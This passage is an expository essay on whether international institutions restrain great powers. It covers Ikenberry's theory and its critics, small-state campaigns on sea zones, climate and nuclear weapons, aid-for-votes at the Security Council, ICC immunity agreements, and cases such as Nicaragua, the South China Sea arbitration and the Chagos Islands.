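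One argument is that an institution strong enough to control weaker members gets its power from the dominant state, which can withdraw it, while an institution that does not depend on the dominant state has no means of constraining it. NATO fits the first description fairly well, since its supreme commander in Europe has always been an American officer and American troops there answer to the US president.

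In *A Flawed Framework*, Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own ability to use force when the stakes are high enough, so joining an alliance cannot prove to its partners that it will never coerce them. He thinks the Soviet threat explains the basics of NATO's Cold War unity without binding.

These objections are convincing for the most important decisions but go too far as a general rule. In the earlier example, an exit cost of 150 keeps the strong state from leaving for a gain of 15 per period, but would not if the gain were 40, which is worth 400 at the same discount factor. As in Stone's model of informal control, an institution can restrain a great power in ordinary disputes and still fail to do so in a crisis.

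Schweller also needed to explain why the allies did not turn against the United States after 1991. He argued that they trusted its intentions because it had little history of imperialism and shared their values. Nau pointed out that this is an odd argument from a realist, because realists expect great powers to expand when they can. Nau also criticized Ikenberry, arguing that if the power gap and the type of government determine whether institutions can bind, then the institutions look more like a result of those conditions than a cause of restraint.

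Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that an institution will not restrain a major power at the moment of decision, but he thought institutions could influence a power's aims and capabilities long before then. Germany, for example, has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO met much of its need for security and status, so a German chancellor in a crisis has none to use. This is a good defence of institutions, but it helps Ikenberry least with the United States, the case most important to his argument. Jervis thought American power and insularity protected the country from much of this influence, and for that reason he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

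### Gruber's go-it-alone power

Ikenberry assumes that weaker states join in return for restraint by the great power. Lloyd Gruber thinks they may join simply because being left out would be worse. In *Ruling the World*, he argues that a state can enter an organization voluntarily and still be worse off than before the organization existed. It stays because the organization's main beneficiaries have what he calls go-it-alone power, meaning they would continue to benefit even if the losers left.

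Suppose a weak state gets a payoff of 10 from the existing situation. Its stronger neighbours then form a trading bloc that would leave it with 7 if it joins and 4 if it stays out. It joins, although it would have preferred no bloc. The neighbours don't have to offer it a vote or any other protection, because they have removed the option it liked best.

Gruber's cases are Europe's monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Canada and the United States signed a trade agreement in 1988, which gave companies selling to Americans a new reason to invest in Canada rather than Mexico. Two years later, Mexico asked for an agreement too. Mexico may have gained from NAFTA, and its president wanted to open the economy anyway, but its request does not prove that it preferred the new situation to the old one. The United States and the European Community used the same kind of power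 to end the Uruguay Round.

Even the 1945 settlement has episodes that fit Gruber better than Ikenberry. Britain was nearly bankrupt when it borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States. In return it had to approve the new monetary institutions and allow foreigners to exchange pounds for dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. It allowed the exchange in July 1947 but stopped it five weeks later because it was running out of dollars. The British had agreed to the terms, but the United States had shown little restraint in setting them. Marshall aid was more generous, though by then Washington was worried about losing Europe to communism.

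Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions that they should avoid according to balance-of-power logic. He disagrees with Gruber about why balancing has declined and why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Gruber's insight is still a useful check on Ikenberry, because a long list of members is little evidence of restraint unless the leading state gave up something it could have kept. A leading state has most reason to make such a concession when it needs the weaker states, as the United States needed European allies in the late 1940s.

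### Ikenberry's later view

*Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisits the book's arguments in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration. It describes that administration as making a "radical assault" on the postwar order, which, according to the book, the United States had built to preserve its own advantages.

In a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry called a collapse of the order "more likely" than before because the second Trump administration was deliberately trying to dismantle it. But he described its institutions as "very hard to kill". He said a president can hollow out NATO but cannot formally leave it without Congress, and organizations such as the World Health Organization can continue with less money and more Chinese influence. Canada,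 Japan and other middle powers have their own reasons to keep these institutions going. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) also predicts that American withdrawals will produce a fragmented world of regional orders rather than outright collapse.

This counts against the prediction that the institutions would disappear, but it does little to rebut Schweller. The World Health Organization can survive an American departure without restraining the United States. Ikenberry distinguishes American dominance from the wider order of rules, and another country could in principle lead that order. Small states would then still have the rules, but the rules would no longer restrain the country they most wanted to bind.

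In his interview, Ikenberry also qualifies his argument about democracy. He thinks other governments may not develop the trust that lasting institutions need, now that they know voters can return a president like Donald Trump to office. He says that polarized countries find it harder to make international commitments, and that Congress will have to reduce presidents' power to act alone, especially on tariffs and security. A democracy's promises are therefore more believable if its main parties both support them and its leader cannot easily cancel them.

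The United States turned against its own order while China was catching up, which is the hardest fact for the original theory to explain. In the example, a declining state gets 65 with the rules and only 50 without them, so it should defend the rules more firmly as its lead shrinks. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, drew the opposite conclusion in January 2025, telling senators that other countries were using the old order against the United States. He may have been wrong about what the rules were worth, but a great power acts on what its leaders believe. Daßler and colleagues had expected a declining founder to make more use of vetoes and threats to leave.

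## Coalitions of small states and how they are divided

Small states have a majority in most worldwide organizations, so they can draft a rule themselves instead of waiting for a great power to offer restraint. They can then collect support for the rule and leave the great powers to accept it or stay out. They have tried this with fishing grounds, the climate, nuclear weapons and the Security Council veto. The results differ widely, mainly because the great powers would have had to give up far more under some of these rules than under others.

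### The 200-mile zones

Until the mid-twentieth century, the main naval powers held that a country's waters ended three miles from its coast, so their fleets could fish close to anyone's shore. Chile claimed rights out to 200 miles in 1947, partly to protect its whaling companies. Peru did the same within weeks, and Ecuador joined them in 1952. The United States rejected these claims, but Ecuador and Peru enforced them by seizing American tuna boats. Ecuador seized about 50 in 1971 alone, and the US government reimbursed the owners for their fines.

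African governments then made the idea easier to accept. In 1972 Kenya proposed an "exclusive economic zone", in which the coastal state would control fish and minerals out to 200 miles while foreign ships and aircraft could still pass freely. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted free passage above all. Many governments also wanted to widen territorial waters to 12 miles, which would have left no open sea in more than a hundred straits, including Gibraltar. At the UN conference on the law of the sea (1973–1982), the great powers accepted the economic zones and obtained a right of passage through the straits.

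This concession was smaller than it looks. The United States and France have the two largest zones in the world, and Congress had already claimed a 200-mile fishing zone in 1976, six years before the conference ended. The main losers were long-distance fishing fleets, such as Japan's, and countries with little or no coast. Singapore gained no zone because Malaysia and Indonesia are so close, although its ambassador, Tommy Koh, presided over the end of the conference.

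The United States voted against the convention because of its rules on seabed mining and has never joined. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proclaimed an American economic zone and promised to respect other countries' zones if they respected American navigation rights. The promise excluded tuna, which migrate through many countries' waters. The Solomon Islands, with fewer than 300,000 people, seized an American tuna boat in 1984, and the United States responded by banning imports of the islands' fish. The United States gave way after the Soviet Union began buying fishing rights from Kiribati. Under a treaty signed in 1987, Pacific island states were to receive $60 million over five years for letting American boats in. The zones eventually restrained the United States even though it had not joined the convention, but the islands needed Soviet competition to achieve this.

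China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. De Villa (2026) recounts in *Koh* that the Philippines has cited the convention to defend its exclusive economic zone in the South China Sea, but China has continued to encroach on it. A legal right to the fish helps a state much less when the intruder's coast guard is far larger than its own.

### The 1.5 °C goal

In 1990 island and low-lying coastal countries formed the Alliance of Small Island States, which now has 39 members. By 2009 the alliance wanted governments to keep global warming below 1.5 °C, because greater warming would threaten the islands' reefs and fresh water, and the existence of some islands. The major economies preferred a limit of 2 °C. More than 100 countries supported 1.5 °C at the Copenhagen climate conference that December, but the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final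 accord largely among themselves. The accord used 2 °C and left 1.5 °C only to be considered in a review by 2015.

The 2009 Copenhagen Accord divided the small island states. It offered poor countries up to $30 billion in climate aid over three years, and the president of the Maldives, Mohamed Nasheed, urged other countries to accept the accord. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money to thirty pieces of silver. A few months later, the United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had opposed the accord.

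The promised review gave the islands two years of formal sessions with scientists, and its 2015 report concluded that warming of 2 °C would not be safe. Meanwhile, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought ministers from rich and poor countries together in what he called the High Ambition Coalition, which the European Union and the United States joined. In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

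In return, the islands gave up the compensation they had wanted for damage from climate change, because the United States would not accept any legal liability. The conference therefore stated that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

The Paris Agreement obliges each country to submit a plan for its emissions and take measures to achieve it, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted these duties more strictly. The UN Environment Programme estimated the same year that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century even if every country carried out its plan in full. In January 2026 the United States left the agreement for the second time.

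The campaign changed governments' stated goals. Scientists who studied the 1.5 °C limit at governments' request reported in 2018 that meeting it would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and many countries and companies then adopted that date. But the goal the islands obtained applies to the world as a whole, and no large emitter owes them a particular share of the cuts.

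### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons decided to write their treaty without the nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, and after four decades many other governments had lost patience. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a ban. The negotiators could decide by vote, so no nuclear power could block the text.

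The United States urged its NATO allies to vote against talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons and to stay away from them. The Netherlands was the only ally to attend, under pressure from its parliament. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

Under Article 1 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test or possess nuclear weapons. The promise binds only the parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not legally restrain any state it was aimed at. NATO's members have also rejected any suggestion that the treaty is helping to create customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

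Membership of the nuclear ban treaty has grown steadily. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025), 99 countries had signed or joined by September 2025, just over half of the world's states. But Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, estimates in its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) that the number of warheads available for use also rose, from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026. The report also counts 33 countries that rely on another state's nuclear weapons for their defence. Like the nuclear-armed states, none of them has joined the treaty.

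Supporters reply that such treaties need time. Norwegian People's Aid compares the ban's growth with that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France and China did not join until 1992. The comparison is weak on the main point, because France and China could join that treaty and keep their weapons, while a nuclear power that joined the ban would have to give up its own.

A better argument is that the treaty banning nuclear weapons binds some of the countries whose help a great power needs. The Philippines and Thailand are American allies and parties to the treaty, so they may not host American nuclear weapons or help anyone use them. This could matter in a future crisis in Asia. So far it has had little effect on the United States, because the United States kept no nuclear weapons in either country when the treaty was written.

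Latin American governments got more out of the nuclear powers by limiting their demands. In their 1967 treaty, they banned nuclear weapons from their own region, and in a protocol they asked the five recognized nuclear powers to promise not to use or threaten to use such weapons against them. The nuclear powers could make that promise without dismantling any warheads. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979, though several attached reservations.

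By December 2026, when the parties to the worldwide ban on nuclear weapons held their first review conference, 101 countries had joined or were joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). In their declaration, the parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties can help victims without the nuclear powers, but many parties are poor, and the countries that carried out the tests are outside the treaty and do not share the cost.

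### A debate after every veto

Liechtenstein asked less of the great powers than any of these campaigns did. Small states cannot abolish the Security Council veto, but the UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost anything, so Liechtenstein's diplomats drafted a standing order for a debate after each veto. They had been gathering support for about two years when Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

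The invasion made the proposal attractive to Russia's rivals. The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 countries that sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it in April 2022 without a vote. The Assembly's president must now call a debate after a veto, unless the Assembly is already discussing the same situation in an emergency session. The country that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly doesn't have to adopt anything.

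Liechtenstein's mandate, which requires the General Assembly to debate each Security Council veto, has worked as written. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, and on 8 June both explained their votes to the Assembly. The United States has since faced debates about its own vetoes on Gaza. The mandate has no end date and applies to all five permanent members.

However, the rule has not made vetoes rare. Vetoes stopped one draft resolution in 2021, the last full year before the rule, and seven in 2024. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members more to disagree about, so the comparison does not prove that the debates had no effect. A government might also drop a planned veto to avoid a debate, and outsiders would rarely learn of it. But permanent members are evidently willing to face a day of criticism for a veto they care about.

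Small states have most easily won rules that great powers could follow without losing much. Liechtenstein also needed only a few able diplomats to run its campaign, so it avoided Olson's problem of getting many countries to share a large burden.

### The Forum of Small States

Few small states can run a campaign like Liechtenstein's, and many struggle to follow what the UN is doing. Chew Tai Soo, who became Singapore's ambassador to the UN in 1991, noticed that small countries outside the recognized groups often missed important negotiations, knew too little about what was going on, and tended to lose elections for seats on UN bodies. In October 1992, Singapore and 15 other countries founded the Forum of Small States to help with these problems.

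The forum is informal and has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. Countries with fewer than 10 million people can join, and they may stay if they outgrow that limit, as Zambia has with nearly 20 million. Members meet several times a year to exchange information and hear from officials and candidates for UN posts. Singapore, which has always chaired the forum, also brings ambassadors from other members on study visits.

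If all 108 members voted together, they would still be 21 votes short of the two thirds needed for an important Assembly resolution when every country votes. They would rarely vote together, because they have little in common except size. Austria led the campaign for the nuclear ban, while Norway relies on American nuclear protection and Belarus hosts Russian weapons. Kuwait is a member along with the Maldives and the Marshall Islands, but at the 2018 climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States in refusing to "welcome" the scientific report on 1.5 °C that the island states had wanted. Landlocked members such as Laos and Lesotho had little to gain from 200-mile zones. The forum avoids these disputes by not taking common positions, which limits it to helping members with their own campaigns.

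Small states are also limited by a lack of staff. The General Assembly's six main committees meet during the same weeks each autumn, and a mission with four diplomats cannot cover them all, let alone the Security Council and dozens of smaller negotiations. A small state has to choose a few subjects and follow others' advice on the rest. The island states have partly solved this in climate talks by dividing the subjects among themselves, so that on each one a single country's negotiator speaks for all of them. They have also used foreign experts. London lawyers advised their alliance from its early years, and Fry, who spoke for Tuvalu, is Australian.

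The Pardee School of Global Studies' *Garčević on the Overlooked Power of Small States in New Op-ed* summarizes the view of Vesko Garčević, a former Montenegrin ambassador, that neither a majority nor a just cause automatically gives small states collective strength. They also need coalitions that hold together, and a great power can make that difficult by offering individual members something they want more than the common rule.

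### Aid for temporary members of the Security Council

The Security Council is a good place to look for such offers because so few votes decide the outcome. If the United States, Britain and France support a resolution while Russia and China abstain, they need the votes of only six of the ten elected members. Many elected members are poor countries that receive American aid.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether developing countries receive more aid while they hold a seat. They used figures for American aid from 1946 to 2001 and for UN aid from 1960 to 2001. They mainly compared each country's aid during its two-year term with its aid at other times, because countries that win seats may differ from those that don't. They also allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends.

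A vote should be worth more when the Council has something important to decide. To measure how important the Council's business was each year, Kuziemko and Werker counted *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and sorted the years into three groups by that count.

| Estimated increase for a member of the Council | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
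| On average | 59% | 8% |
| In the years with most coverage | almost 170% | 53% |
| Typical extra amount, on average | $16 million | $1 million |
| Typical extra amount in the years with most coverage | $45 million | $8 million |

In the years with the least news coverage, members got essentially no extra American aid. This is the best evidence that the United States was paying for influence. A country campaigns for its seat years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during its term, so its diplomats' skill does not explain why aid rose much more in some years than in others.

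The timing of the extra aid counts against two innocent explanations for some of it. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the year of the election, and fell back almost to its old level once the term was over. If a country had won both the seat and the aid because it was becoming more prominent, its aid would probably have started rising before the election. Nor does it seem likely that the seat had drawn donors' attention to a poor country's needs, since they would probably have kept giving more after the term ended.

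The rise in UN aid came mostly from UNICEF, the children's fund, whose directors had all been American since 1947. Its aid to Council members rose by about 63 per cent in the years with the most coverage. Other large UN agencies showed no clear increase. This suggests that the United States was using an agency it could influence, and that small states were not simply trading favours among themselves.

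The 170 per cent figure partly reflects a calculation that treats a change from no aid to some aid as an enormous percentage increase. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years in which a country received no American aid, the estimated increase in the busiest years was about 40 per cent. The average figure of 8 per cent for UN aid was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for extra American aid in important years is good, but the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on the method.

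The study also cannot show that aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. Governments rarely call a vote they expect to lose. Donors can also threaten to withdraw aid. Yemen voted against authorizing force against Iraq in 1990, and the United States then cut its aid. In early 2003, however, the United States and Britain could not find nine votes for a resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq, despite heavy pressure on elected members such as Chile, Mexico, Angola and Cameroon. They withdrew the draft and invaded anyway.

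The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025, so a seat may not bring the same rewards in 2026. The US government can still press small states in other ways. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization met to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which Pacific island states had promoted for years. The US government threatened countries that supported the charge with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on their officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

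### Agreements to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court

The United States used a similar method on a much larger scale against the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Small states helped greatly to create the court, and Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea at the UN in 1989. Although the United States is not a member, the court can try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory, and American officials feared that it would prosecute their soldiers.

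The United States could not rewrite the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, so it approached the court's members one at a time. Under Article 98(2) of the treaty, the court may not ask a country to surrender a person if doing so would break certain agreements with the state that sent that person. From 2002 the United States asked governments to sign such agreements, promising not to hand over any American without Washington's consent. A *Joint Opinion* by international lawyers for two human rights groups argued that the article covers only people whom a government has sent abroad, such as soldiers and diplomats. On that reading, a member could not lawfully promise to protect all Americans, including tourists and businessmen.

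To press members of the International Criminal Court to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it, Congress barred military aid from 1 July 2003 to those that had not signed, unless the president granted a waiver. NATO members and some other close allies were exempt, so the penalty fell mainly on weaker countries. Congress later restricted economic aid as well, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)* describes.

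By May 2007 about 100 governments had reportedly signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and 54 had publicly refused, according to Cotton. The first figure exaggerates the damage to the court, because some of the signatories had never joined it. But the US campaign did divide the court's supporters. In the Caribbean, for example, Antigua and Barbuda and Belize signed, while Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago refused and lost US military aid.

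*Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley 2007) used these choices to study whether treaties change what countries do. This is difficult to test because countries often keep treaties only because they join the ones they would have obeyed anyway. In that case the treaty "screens" countries, sorting them without changing their behavior. The American campaign offered a better test because members of the court were suddenly penalized for keeping a promise they had already made.

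American power and the threat to military aid explained only some of the signatures. Kelley found that many governments that refused to sign spoke of the court's moral value. Countries with a strong rule of law at home also stressed that they had to keep their commitment. Kelley concluded that treaties constrain states as well as screening out those unlikely to comply.

Governments may give noble reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The European Union had told its members and applicants what kinds of agreement they could accept, so a country hoping to join had a practical reason to refuse. But Barbados had no such hope and little to gain from offending Washington. The result is encouraging for small states that want to bind a great power. The court's treaty restrained some of the countries whose help the United States wanted, though not the United States itself, and a coalition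 of such countries is harder to buy off.

The agreements outlasted the penalties. American commanders complained that cutting off military training was reducing their influence in Latin America, and Congress repealed the ban on training in 2006 and the rest of the military aid ban in 2008. Barack Obama's administration cooperated more with the court but kept the agreements, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020). The agreements' standard text keeps them in force until a year after either side gives notice, so a small state that signed in 2003 to save its aid can still be bound long after the threat has gone. The United States has since turned to sanctioning the court's judges and prosecutors.

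## Small states taking great powers to court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so a small state with a complaint against a great power has to go to a court or tribunal that hears disputes between states. It doesn't need a majority or coalition to sue there, but the court must have jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case, which depends on the great power's consent.

### How a state comes before an international court

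The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which has 15 judges, is the United Nations' main court. Every UN member is a party to the court's statute, but this alone does not allow other states to sue it there. Two states may agree to send the court a particular dispute, as neighbours often do over a border. A state may also join a treaty that gives the court power over disputes about that treaty.

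The broadest form of consent is a declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction, which lets the court hear later cases against a state without seeking its consent again. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that makes one may in principle sue any other that has accepted the same obligation, and must appear if such a state sues it. A state can also consent after another state has filed a case against it. The International Court of Justice dates the first example to 2003, when France agreed to answer a suit by the Republic of the Congo. France risked little by agreeing, because the suit concerned a French criminal investigation of Congolese officials.

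Only about 75 of the UN's 193 members accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and they can attach conditions or withdraw. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts it. France ended its acceptance in January 1974, months after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States ended its acceptance after Nicaragua sued it. When a small state sues a great power that has accepted jurisdiction, the great power may withdraw its acceptance, and other small states can then no longer sue it on that basis.

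Some treaties make consent harder to withhold because a government that wants the treaty's other benefits must accept that it may be sued. The World Trade Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea both work this way. The UN General Assembly can also vote to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question without the consent of the state concerned, but the opinion is not binding.

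### The Marshall Islands and nuclear disarmament

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, with about 50,000 people, filed nine applications at the International Court of Justice, one against each nuclear-armed state, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. It asked the judges to declare that these states had broken a duty to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and to give them a year to start complying, but it did not ask for money.

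Six of the nine had not accepted compulsory jurisdiction: the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea. The Marshall Islands invited them to consent, but none did, so those suits never began. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted compulsory jurisdiction. Britain's declaration excluded suits by any state that had made its own declaration less than twelve months earlier, and the Marshall Islands filed exactly a year after depositing its declaration.

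In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice upheld Britain's objection that no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The court reasoned that Britain could not have known before the suit that the islands accused it of breaking the law. The islands had criticized the nuclear powers at a conference in Mexico two months before suing, but only in general terms, and Britain had not attended. The judges split eight to eight, according to the Associated Press (2016), and their president, Ronny Abraham, broke the tie. Six of the eight judges in the majority came from nuclear-armed countries. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, accused the court of bowing to the nuclear powers.

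Another small state could have met the new requirement by sending a letter of complaint before it sued. In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognized nuclear powers also take part.

### What a ruling can do without force

A small state that wins at the International Court of Justice may ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. Any effect a ruling has on a great power must therefore come by other means.

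- **Reputation:** other governments may trust the loser's promises less if it ignores the ruling.
- **Domestic pressure:** legislators, judges or voters in the losing country may use the ruling against their own government.
- **Other states' conduct:** third countries and organizations may begin to treat the winner's rights as settled.
- **Bargaining position:** the winner may gain a claim that the loser will pay to settle.

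### Nicaragua and the United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Early in 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency also had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours, and on 9 April Nicaragua sued the United States.

The United States expected the suit. Three days before Nicaragua filed it, Secretary of State George Shultz told the UN that American acceptance of the court's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for two years. But the American declaration of 1946 promised six months' notice before it ended, and the judges held the United States to that promise. American lawyers had a better argument that Nicaragua had not completed the formalities of its own 1929 acceptance. The judges upheld jurisdiction based on the declarations by 11 votes to 5, and based on a 1956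 commercial treaty by 14 to 2. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985.

On 27 June 1986, judges at the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to three that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. The United States had said it was helping to defend El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying rebels. The judges found that supplying the rebels did not amount to an armed attack by Nicaragua, and that El Salvador had not asked for such help at the time. They ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Nicaragua had put its direct losses at no less than $370 million.

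Nicaragua's best hope was domestic pressure through Congress. The day after it sued, the Senate voted 84 to 12 against paying for the mining, and that October Congress cut off military aid to the contras. But many senators were angry because the CIA had not properly told them about the mines, so the lawsuit probably added little. The judgment seems to have had even less effect. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras two days before the ruling, and Congress still gave the measure final approval that autumn. When Congress finally refused further military aid in February 1988, opponents could cite a Central American peace plan and a White House scandal over secret arms sales.

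The United States also vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the court's judgment. In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that needed American aid, and Washington wanted the case closed. Nicaragua withdrew it in September 1991, before the judges had set the compensation.

### The Philippines and China

China does not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, but by joining the Convention on the Law of the Sea it agreed to arbitration of disputes about the convention's meaning. Members may exclude certain subjects from arbitration, and in 2006 China excluded sea boundaries and military activities, among others. The convention does not cover ownership of islands. The Philippines began its case in January 2013, after Chinese ships had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground off the main Philippine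 island. Its lawyers had to avoid island ownership and the subjects China had excluded. They included Paul Reichler, an American who had represented Nicaragua against the United States.

The Philippines' lawyers asked what rights at sea the convention allows, regardless of who owns the land. China claims historic rights inside a nine-dash line that encloses most of the South China Sea. The arbitrators could reject that claim without deciding who owned any reef. They could also decide whether the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, could support a community. If the islands could not, they would generate no 200-mile zones, China's zones could not overlap with the Philippines' in the areas at issue, and the arbitrators would not need to draw a boundary.

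China refused to take part. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) explains that such a case can proceed without one of the parties, but that the arbitrators must then satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded. Here the arbitrators questioned the Philippine side, appointed their own experts and treated China's published position paper as an objection to their jurisdiction.

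On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously gave the Philippines most of what it wanted. They found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line, and that none of the Spratlys could generate a 200-mile zone. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building artificial islands. They declined to rule on a stand-off between the two countries' forces at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities.

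China has not complied with the award. Its ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" on its tenth anniversary (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*). Rodrigo Duterte, who became Philippine president two weeks before the award, set it aside while he sought Chinese investment, and China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal for a time. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took up the award again, and Chinese coast guard ships have repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine vessels.

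The award has had more effect on other states' conduct, though less than Manila would like. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington research centre, considers international pressure the only means of enforcement. Its *Arbitration Support Tracker* shows that most countries have taken no position and that none of the Philippines' Southeast Asian neighbours has formally endorsed the ruling. In July 2026 the United States and 13 other countries issued a joint statement supporting the ruling. Responsible Statecraft's *Why can't the US get Southeast Asia's support* (2026) reports that governments in the region consider China's claims extreme but will not join Washington in condemning them. A Chinese state newspaper dismissed the statement as "a piece of waste paper", according to the Asia Media Centre's *Manila marks a decade of the South China Sea ruling* (2026).

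Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (2026) argues that the award has helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. Indonesia's use of the award supports this, since it cited the ruling in 2020 when it rejected Chinese claims near its islands. ICAS's *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* objects that the procedure never produced a result both sides accept as final, and that it is poorly suited to disputes about sovereignty and history. The two judgements are compatible, because other governments gained an authoritative argument against China's nine-dash line even though Filipino fishermen did not regain secure access to Scarborough Shoal.

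### Mauritius and the Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base on Diego Garcia, the largest island (ABC News, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, 2026). Mauritius could not sue at the International Court of Justice because Britain's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. When Mauritius considered leaving the Commonwealth to avoid this exclusion, Britain extended it to former members.

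Mauritius looked for legal routes that did not need new consent from Britain. In 2015 it won a law-of-the-sea arbitration over a marine park that Britain had declared around the Chagos Islands, but most of the arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction to decide who owned the islands. Mauritius then turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted 94 to 15 in 2017 to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In February 2019 the court advised, by 13 votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly gave Britain six months to leave, but Britain did not withdraw by the deadline.

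Over the next two years, other bodies began to treat the question as settled. The Universal Postal Union stopped recognizing British stamps for the territory. In 2021 judges of the law of the sea tribunal inferred from the opinion that the islands belonged to Mauritius when deciding whether they could fix the sea boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives. A tribunal with power to bind Britain might draw the same inference.

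Britain opened negotiations in 2022. In May 2025 it signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty and let Britain lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, at £120 million or more a year. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain had no realistic prospect of winning if Mauritius went to court again. He had an obvious reason to stress the legal danger, and his opponents thought he exaggerated it. But earlier governments had promised to hand over the islands only once Britain no longer needed them for defence, and Starmer agreed to hand them over while the base was in full use. Mauritius could not close the base, but its lawyers had given it a claim that Britain would pay to settle, which makes this the clearest case of a changed bargaining position.

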